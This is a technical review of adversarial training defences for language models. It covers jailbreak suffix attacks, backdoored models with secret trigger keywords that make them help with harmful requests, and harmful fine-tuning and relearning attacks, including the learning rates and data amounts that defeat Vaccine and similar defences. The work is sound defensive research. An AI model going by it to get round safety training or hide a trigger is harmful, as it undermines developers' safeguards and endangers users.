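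Containment can hold by design, as in Dong and colleagues' synonym regions, but at a high cost in clean accuracy.

If an attacker appends 20 tokens to a 10-token request, the model receives 30 vectors, which no shift of the original 10 can reproduce. An embedding shift also changes the request's own vectors, whereas a suffix in most chat models leaves them unchanged at every layer, because each token can draw information only from earlier ones. The suffix instead influences the answer through the extra vectors that later tokens attend to.

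Training on short adversarial suffixes can protect against longer ones. According to *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt M$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length proportional to $M$. In its experiments on real language models, attack success rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training. But those models were trained on text suffixes, which embedding-space training doesn't use.

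### Fu and Wang's regression model

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang replace the chat model with one simple enough to solve. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, followed by a query $x_q$. The hidden weights $w$ change with every prompt, so the model must predict $w\cdot x_q$ from the examples. The $x_i$ come from a normal distribution with covariance $\Lambda$.

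The model is a single attention layer without the usual softmax. An embedding matrix $W$ first turns each $x_i$ into $Wx_i$. With the starting weights that Fu and Wang assume, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(Wx_i)^\top A\,W x_q ,$$

where $A$ combines the layer's other trained weights. During training, an adversary may shift each embedded example $Wx_i$ by up to $\epsilon$. During testing, a different adversary shifts the last $M$ raw inputs $x_i$ by up to $\rho$.

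Fu and Wang call the test a suffix attack, but it adds no examples, so the theory covers the step from embeddings to inputs but not the change in length. The theory also limits how far each input can move. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) shows that without a limit, an attacker can change the prompt to make a linear transformer give any answer the attacker chooses. In that work, adversarial training made this much harder, even for some attacks stronger than those used in training.

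The exact worst-case loss is difficult to minimise, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on it, called a surrogate loss. It has four terms, two of which stay at zero throughout training. The other two are

$$2\,\mathbb E\,(\hat y-y_q)^2\;+\;2\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\;\mathbb E\,\|A\,W x_q\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the error on clean prompts. The second penalises large weights, as ridge regression does, and the penalty grows with the radius. For a fixed $W$, the best predictor is

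$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,x_i^\top W^\top\big(W\Gamma_N\Lambda W^\top+\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\epsilon^2 I\big)^{-1}W\Lambda\,x_q ,$$

where $\Gamma_N$ approaches $\Lambda$ as the number of examples grows. The $\epsilon^2$ sits inside an inverse, so a larger radius makes predictions smaller.

Let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of $W$. Fu and Wang prove that the model's average loss under the input attack, its robust risk, is at most

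$$\mathcal O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal O(1),$$

where $\mathcal O$ hides constant factors. The first term falls as $\epsilon$ rises. They conclude that this explains why training on perturbed embeddings protects against attacks on the input.

### The one-dimensional case

The formulas become easy to check when every $x_i$ is a single number with variance 1 and the prompt contains very many examples. The trained model then predicts

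$$\hat y=\frac{W^2}{W^2+\epsilon^2}\;w\,x_q ,$$

which is the right answer multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. With $W=1$, the factor is 0.8 at a radius of 0.5, and 0.5 at a radius of 1.

This shrinkage limits the attacker. Suppose the attacker can shift every example by $\rho=0.5$. The labels have an average size of about $0.8\,|w|$, so the best attack moves the model's estimate of $w$ by about 40%. Multiplying the prediction by 0.5 halves the effect to 20% of the right answer, but it also makes the model wrong by 50% before any attack.

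The next table gives errors as fractions of the right answer. The robust risk is half the mean squared error under attack. The last column is the upper bound that follows from the proof, with one correction explained below.

| Radius $\epsilon$ | Factor | Clean error | Shift the attacker can cause | Worst-case error | Robust risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 2.25 |
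| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 1.31 |

As the radius grows, the bound falls but the actual risk triples, because the clean error grows faster than the attacker's influence shrinks. Shrinking the prediction helps only if the attacker can move the estimate by more than the estimate's own size, which requires a $\rho$ above about 1.25. In that case the best shrinkage factor is zero, which corresponds to a chat model that refuses everything.

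A larger $W$ removes both the protection and the damage. With $W=10$ and a radius of 1, the factor is $100/101\approx0.99$. The surrogate loss, which is $2\epsilon^2/(W^2+\epsilon^2)$ once the other weights are optimal, falls from 1 at $W=1$ to 0.02. Training that can change $W$ will therefore increase it. Miyato and colleagues prevented the same problem by normalising their embeddings. Fu and Wang's proof treats a term that depends on $W$ as a constant, so it finds the best predictor for a given $W$ but does not optimise $W$ itself.

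### What the theorem establishes

One step in the proof makes the bound and the risk move in opposite directions. If $s$ is the shrinkage factor, the clean mean squared error in one dimension is $(1-s)^2=1-2s+s^2$. Fu and Wang drop the $-2s$, which keeps the upper bound valid because removing a negative term can only raise it. But that term lowers the error when the model predicts correctly. The remaining expression, $1+s^2$, is smallest at $s=0$, where the model's output does not depend on its input.

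The constant 1 is the mean squared label. A model that always answers zero has a risk of half that, so the bound can never show that the trained model does better.

The $M\rho^2/N^2$ term in the bound also seems to be missing a factor of $M$. If an attacker shifts all $N$ examples, the term equals $\rho^2/N$, which goes to zero as the prompt gets longer. But the attack moves the model's estimate by the same 40% however many examples there are. The table uses $M^2\rho^2/N^2$, which fixes this without changing how the bound depends on $\epsilon$.

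The theorem shows that an upper bound falls as the embedding radius grows, for a one-layer linear model with a surrogate loss and a fixed embedding matrix. It doesn't show that the model becomes more robust. Fu and Wang's experiments on six chat models are better evidence that the training works, but they don't test this explanation of why it works.

### When robustness needs different features

With several dimensions, a model can rely less on the features that are easiest to attack, as well as shrink its predictions. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proves an exact result of this kind for linear transformers that learn to sort inputs into two classes. The attacker shifts the query but leaves the examples in the prompt clean.

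Let $\mu$ be the average of the features for one class (it is $-\mu$ for the other) and $\Sigma$ their covariance. In suitable coordinates, the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack has the weights

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu ,$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's radius. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.04. Without an attack, the best weights are $(1,\,5)$, because the second feature is weak but has little noise. At a radius of about 0.21, $\tau$ is 0.16 and the best weights are about $(0.86,\,1)$. The error under attack falls from 25.7% to 18.8%, and the clean error rises from 7.9% to 11.5%.

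Kumano proves that after adversarial training on many tasks, a deep enough linear transformer approaches this optimum even on tasks it has not seen. Ordinary training falls short of it however much data there is, unless all the useful directions have the same noise level, as is always true with one dimension. The loss in clean accuracy also remains with unlimited data. In experiments with six-layer transformers that use softmax, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack on Tiny ImageNet from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.

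These guarantees are stronger than Fu and Wang's, but they cover an easier case, where the attacker in testing shifts the same vector within the same radius as in training. Kumano's theorem therefore gives a reason why adversarial training can work, but doesn't explain why robustness to changes in embeddings would carry over to text attacks.

### Smoothness, refusal and coverage

Text attacks leave the ball, so any protection must come from something they share with embedding shifts. One candidate is a flatter loss. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the harmful answer at one token. To first order, replacing a token with embedding $e_u$ by one with embedding $e_v$ changes that loss by

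$$g\cdot(e_v-e_u).$$

GCG uses this expression to choose its candidates. If training halves the gradient and the loss stays roughly linear well beyond the training radius, a token swap changes the loss half as much. GCG's reliance on gradients could explain why CAT protects better against it than against PAIR, which needs none. But misleading gradients can't fully explain CAT's protection, since in Fu and Wang's experiments it also protected most models against BEAST, which doesn't need gradients either.

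Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted LAT protected Llama-3 much less against GCG than targeted LAT did. Smoothness doesn't easily explain this difference, because untargeted LAT should also flatten the model's response to perturbations.

That result fits better with an explanation based on refusal. Perhaps very different attacks all work by suppressing the same internal signal, and training teaches the model to keep refusing even when that signal is weak. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) supports this with an attack that keeps the text the same but splits it into unusual tokens, which can also change the number of vectors. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Adversarial splits made a refusal probe less accurate, but they harmed a topic probe no more than random splits of the same depth did.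 Adding a refusal direction back to the activations restored refusal.

So the model still seems to represent what the attacked prompt is about, and the attack mainly disrupts the signal to refuse. This doesn't show that embedding-space training repairs that signal. Abbas and colleagues found that refusal is organised differently after embedding-space training than after LAT, so the two methods may protect in different ways.

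A third possibility is that the ball, although too small to contain text attacks, contains points between them that are useful to train on. In *MixAT*, perturbing a rewritten request produced the prompt least similar to the original request and, overall, closer to GCG's prompts. MixAT's lead over DualAT also suggests this, but at the standard setting MixAT perturbs every batch and DualAT perturbs only half of them, so some of the lead may come from training on twice as many perturbed examples.

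The near-perfect correlation between embedding loss and GCG loss doesn't help to choose, because all three explanations predict it.

### An experiment that could separate them

One could train copies of the same chat model on the same requests, refusals and ordinary conversations, and change only the perturbation:

1. The usual search for a shift that makes the harmful answer likely.
2. The same search, with the refusal signal in the middle layers held at its normal value.
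3. A change that lowers only the refusal signal, by as much as the first search does.
4. No search for harmful answers, only a penalty that makes the loss as flat as in the first copy.

All four copies should refuse the same share of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The tests should include rewritten prompts and a suffix search that doesn't use gradients.

If the protection comes from smoothness, the fourth copy should be about as robust as the first. If it comes from refusal, the third copy should be about as robust as the first, and the second and fourth should gain little. If it comes from coverage, it should fade as attack prompts get further from the training prompts, and MixAT should keep its lead over DualAT when both train on equally many perturbed examples.

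Another test takes less compute because it needs only one trained model. Researchers choose a text attack that breaks the original model but not the trained one. While the trained model processes the attack, they lower its refusal signal by the amount the attack lowers it in the original. If the trained model then gives the harmful answer, the protection depends on that signal. They have to find the refusal direction in the trained model, because training may have moved it.

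## Checking hidden triggers and later fine-tuning

Some attacks change a model's weights instead of its prompt. Someone who controls part of the training data can plant a hidden trigger, and someone who gets hold of the finished model can fine-tune it on harmful examples. In one set of experiments, training on perturbed activations removed most of the effect of hidden triggers. This training has mostly helped against later harmful fine-tuning only when the fine-tuning was mild.

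### Removing a trigger nobody knows

Sheshadri and colleagues used five models that Rando and colleagues had poisoned. Each model responds safely unless the prompt contains a secret keyword, in which case it helps with harmful requests. Sheshadri's team assumed that the developer doesn't know the keyword and has only a rough idea of the planted behaviour. They therefore trained on a separate dataset, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless pairs, rather than on the models' own triggered answers.

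The baseline uses preference training (DPO) to make the model favour the harmless answer in each pair, for 1,024 steps of 16 examples. The LAT version first searches for perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 that make the model prefer the harmful answer, then trains it to prefer the harmless one despite them. Both versions alternate this training with unperturbed training on helpful answers. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran both versions with a red team's guesses at the keywords added to the training prompts.

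The table shows safety scores for answers to prompts containing the real keyword. The scores come from a reward model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, and higher scores mean safer answers.

| Keyword | Before | DPO | DPO and LAT | DPO, guessed keywords | DPO and LAT, guessed keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
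| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone slightly strengthened the trigger, resulting in a score of −12.7, while LAT with guessed keywords raised the score to 2.4.

DPO probably has so little effect because the keyword never appears in training. LAT's search only has to find activations like those the keyword would cause, not the keyword itself, as Jermyn argued for LAT in general.

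Adding LAT to DPO had small side effects. On the four models with both scores, it changed the reward on prompts without the keyword by between −0.5 and +0.1. MMLU scores fell by less than one percentage point.

The planted triggers still had some effect after LAT, so Sheshadri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that it solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which adversarial training fails to remove a trigger or even strengthens it. After DPO and LAT, the four models in the table scored 3.9 to 4.3 without the keyword, and adding the keyword lowered the reward by 1.1 to 3.9 points. The search also targeted harmful answers, which the triggers had been planted to produce. A trigger that makes a model write insecure code would need a different target, which a developer might not think of. Casper and colleagues' untargeted version doesn't require the developer to guess the target, but it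 removed planted triggers less reliably.

### Vaccine: resisting embedding drift

Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune a model on examples they upload. A few harmful examples among the ordinary ones can undo the model's safety training. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) looked for the cause by running the safety-training examples through a model before and after such fine-tuning. The more harmful data the fine-tuning set contained, the further the hidden activations moved, a shift they call harmful embedding drift.

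If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning changes the matrix to $W+\Delta W$, the output moves from $Wx$ to $Wx+\Delta W x$. For that input, a change in the weights has the same effect as a shift $\Delta W x$ in the activations. Vaccine therefore trains the model to keep giving safe answers while its activations are shifted at every layer $l$:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_L)\|_2\le\rho}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal L\big(\tilde f_L\circ\cdots\circ\tilde f_1(x_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \tilde f_l(e)=f_l(e)+\epsilon_l .$$

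Here $x_i$ is a harmful prompt, embedded as vectors, and $y_i$ a safe answer. The perturbation is untargeted, so the method needs no harmful answers. All the layers share one radius $\rho$. Each update takes two passes:

1. Run the model forward and backward on a batch without a perturbation, and record the gradient $g_l$ of the loss with respect to each layer's activations. Set $\epsilon_l=\rho\,g_l/\sqrt{\sum_k\|g_k\|_2^2}$.
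2. Run the model forward and backward on the same batch with each $\epsilon_l$ added to its layer, and update the weights with the resulting gradient.

If two layers have gradients of length 3 and 4, the combined length is 5, so at $\rho=2$ the layers get perturbations of length 1.2 and 1.6. For Llama-2-7B, the extra pass increases the time per update from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds but adds about 0.1 GB of memory.

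In the main experiment, they trained the base version of Llama-2-7B for safety, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples for a customer who wants to classify film reviews. A moderation model checked the fine-tuned model's answers to 500 new harmful prompts, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers it flagged as unsafe. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the accuracy on the customer's task, both in percent.

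| Harmful share of the customer's data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 / 94.2 | 42.4 / 92.6 |
| 1% | 49.8 / 94.4 | 42.2 / 92.6 |
| 5% | 52.6 / 94.8 | 42.8 / 93.0 |
| 10% | 55.2 / 94.4 | 48.2 / 93.8 |
| 20% | 60.0 / 94.2 | 56.6 / 95.0 |

Vaccine has the lower harmful score in every row, but much of the gap exists even with no harmful data, so the change from the top row is a better measure of resistance. With 5% harmful data, the score rises by 4.0 points after ordinary safety training and by 0.4 with Vaccine. With 20%, it rises by 11.4 points after ordinary training and by 14.2 with Vaccine. So Vaccine seems to resist small amounts of harmful data but not larger ones. The safety training was also weak, since the Vaccine model had a harmful score of 43.8 even before the customer's fine-tuning.

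The benefit also depended on the task. With the default data mix, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 67.8 to 54.0 when the customer's data were general instructions, but only from 68.4 to 65.0 when they were GSM8K maths problems.

Raising the radius from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2, but also lowered task accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. Random noise gave a much worse trade-off, with one noise level producing a harmful score of 53.6 and only 69.6% accuracy.

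### T-Vaccine: perturbing selected layers

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Targeted Vaccine* that perturbing every layer was counterproductive. The harmful score was 14.6 when they perturbed roughly the first 20 of Llama-2's 32 layers and 23.75 when they perturbed all 32. The last ten layers also had the smallest gradients on harmful answers.

Their method, T-Vaccine, uses those gradients to choose layers. It measures the gradient norm $s_l$ at each layer on a batch of harmful prompts and answers, and gives the layer a selection probability of $s_l/\sum_k s_k$. Three layers with norms of 6, 3 and 1 would get probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At each update, it draws eight layers, perturbs and trains them, and freezes the rest. It recomputes the probabilities at regular intervals. Unlike Vaccine, it needs harmful answers, and Liu, Lin and colleagues used 200.

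The next table shows harmful scores for Llama-2-7B, again with film reviews as the customer's task. Task accuracy is an average over five shares of harmful data, one of which the table omits.

| Safety training | 0% harmful | 10% | 20% | 40% | Task accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 30.9 | 71.9 | 79.2 | 94.4% | 33.8 GB |
| Vaccine | 1.2 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 59.9 | 91.6% | 34.3 GB |
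| T-Vaccine | 0.8 | 15.0 | 30.3 | 48.3 | 92.0% | 23.5 GB |

These results are better evidence for Vaccine than the original results, because all three models are almost equally safe after clean fine-tuning and differ only when the data contain harmful examples. They don't show how much of T-Vaccine's advantage comes from its choice of layers, because it also trains only a quarter of the layers at a time. On GSM8K, T-Vaccine cut the harmful score from 69.7 to 18.0, but accuracy fell from 17.6% to 14.0%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

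### Higher learning rates and longer training

Both papers fine-tuned on the customer's data at a learning rate of 0.00001. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author with Vaccine, raised the rate to 0.0001 and used 5,000 examples. Over harmful shares from zero to 50%, the harmful score averaged 73.7 with Vaccine and 73.5 with ordinary safety training. With 5% harmful data, Vaccine scored 80.2 and ordinary training 76.7. *Antidote* points out that some tasks need the higher rate for good accuracy, so even a well-meaning customer might choose it.

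One would expect this failure from a defence with a fixed radius. To first order, a tenfold learning rate moves both the weights and the activations ten times as far in the same number of steps. The developer has to choose $\rho$ before knowing how far someone else will move the weights.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues tested longer training directly in *A Few Steps Further* (2026). They applied six defences, including Vaccine, to each of four chat models, then fine-tuned the defended models on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. Each run therefore included 27,000 exposures to a harmful example. For film reviews, the default setting in the Vaccine and T-Vaccine papers is 100 harmful examples and 20 epochs, or 2,000 exposures.

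Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest increase was only 0.022. At the highest rate, Vaccine on Llama-2 went from 0.013 to 0.393. Its score on general multiple-choice questions rose from 0.451 to 0.537 during the attack, so the attacker didn't have to sacrifice ability. On Llama-3.1, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

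One defence, VAA, withstood the attack on one model, Zephyr. VAA perturbs the weights during safety training, and it kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the VAA-trained Zephyr started with a general score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. Each run used a single random seed, and a longer attack might break VAA too.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) chooses the attacker's settings by automatic search, with 40 trials for most attacks on each model. On two versions of Llama-3-8B, T-Vaccine lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 40% to 8% before any attack, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. The models copied example answers, stopped early or refused. T-Vaccine's safety training contains no ordinary conversations, which may explain much of the damage. Its developers measured accuracy only after fine-tuning on the customer's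 task, so they would have missed this damage. Harmful fine-tuning still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

A faulty reimplementation of T-Vaccine is unlikely to explain the result, because Hossain and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments on Llama-2 and got a harmful score of 7%, better than the published 15%. The method seems to work in the setting its developers chose but fail in harder ones.

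They also attacked a released LAT version of Llama-3-8B, trained to resist jailbreaks. After harmful fine-tuning, it refused about as rarely as the undefended model. So training a model to resist jailbreak prompts doesn't necessarily protect it against later fine-tuning.

Some recent comparisons still use the mild setting. For example, *Beyond Average Safety* (September 2026) compared Vaccine with newer defences using 1,000 examples, 20 epochs and a learning rate of 0.00001 in every experiment.

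### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model rather than teach it to refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to several unlearning methods. They optimized perturbations to bring the knowledge back and trained the model not to use it even when perturbed.

In a small test, they made Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter by training it towards generic replacement text and away from the books. Adding LAT lowered a score for familiarity with the books from 0.066 to 0.034 under jailbreak prompts, and from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt included plot summaries. The original model scored 0.463 and 0.575, so unlearning without LAT accounted for most of the drop. MMLU fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

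They then removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B with two methods. Gradient ascent (GA) makes the unwanted texts less likely, while RMU pushes the activations for those texts towards a random vector. For the relearning attack, they trained the model 20 times on the same two unwanted texts. The table gives percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions after relearning, with standard errors over three seeds. Guessing would give 25%.

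| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| GA | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 42.2 ± 0.9 |
| GA and LAT | 55.4 ± 3.8 | 40.0 ± 1.1 |
| RMU | 50.3 ± 5.8 | 35.0 ± 1.2 |
| RMU and LAT | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 31.0 ± 2.0 |

Two texts were enough to restore all the biology knowledge that GA had suppressed. On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when LAT was not used and 59.9% when it was. Relearning closed less of the gap with LAT in all four comparisons, but no difference exceeds two standard errors, and the difference for RMU on biology is less than one standard error. For RMU, LAT lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points and the score on AGIEval, a set of human exam questions, by 2.1 points. For GA, LAT raised the AGIEval score from 30.2% to 32.1%.

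A later test with a wider range of attacks did not reproduce the advantage. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B with and without LAT. Before any attack, biology accuracy was 32% with LAT and 26% without it. After the most effective attack on the weights or activations, it was 64% with LAT and 57% without it, an increase of about the same size for both. They compared the checkpoints with the best balance of unlearning and ordinary ability, so a checkpoint chosen for robustness might have done better. Still, several of Sheshadri's co-authors took part in this test, which makes an unfair implementation of LAT less likely.

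### How to check a claim of resistance

A single fine-tuning run says little about a defence, because the person doing the fine-tuning chooses the settings. The table suggests ranges to cover.

| Vary | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 16 to several thousand, with checkpoints along the way | Che and colleagues undid unlearning within 16 steps, while other defences fail later |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Vaccine's advantage disappeared in tests at 0.0001 |
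| Harmful share | 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 100% | Vaccine's lead shrank from 9.8 points at 5% to 3.4 at 20% |
| Kind of data | Harmful answers, the user's task and ordinary web text | Harmless text can also undo a defence |
| Random seed | At least three for both the defence and the attack | Results can reverse |

Testing with harmless data matters because users can undo a defence without meaning to. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that fine-tuning on ordinary web text restored unlearned biology knowledge, in most cases within 100 steps. Results can also depend on the random seed. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes a defence that, at a learning rate of 0.00008, survived three epochs with one seed and failed within one epoch with another.

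*Antibody* (2026) tests its defence against later fine-tuning with 10 to 100 epochs and a range of learning rates. The harmful score stays below 10% at every number of epochs, but it starts to climb at a learning rate of 0.0001. The full method also reweights the customer's examples during fine-tuning, which a company can do if it runs the fine-tuning itself but not if it releases the weights.

Testers should report accuracy on the user's own task with every harmfulness score, because a model that can't learn anything new can't learn harmful behaviour either. Huang, Hu and Liu combined Vaccine with a strong penalty on changing important weights. For the customer with maths problems, the harmful score fell from 69.4 to 42.8, but accuracy fell from 20.2% to 6.2%, not far above the 2.2% before any fine-tuning. Testers should therefore find the learning rate and number of epochs that the task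 needs on an undefended model, then use values at least as high on the defended one.

General ability should be tested separately before fine-tuning starts, or damage like T-Vaccine's will go unnoticed. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its pre-attack MMLU-Pro score. This excludes attacks that badly damage the model, but if the defence has already damaged it badly, its pre-attack score is already low and 90% of that is a very low standard. The absolute score should therefore be reported too.

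To test a defence against hidden triggers, a tester can plant several that cause different behaviours and keep some secret from whoever trains the defence. The main measure is the difference between the model's answers with and without the trigger, since a defence can improve both but leave much of the difference in place. At least one planted behaviour should be one the defence did not target, such as writing insecure code when LAT was trained against harmful answers.
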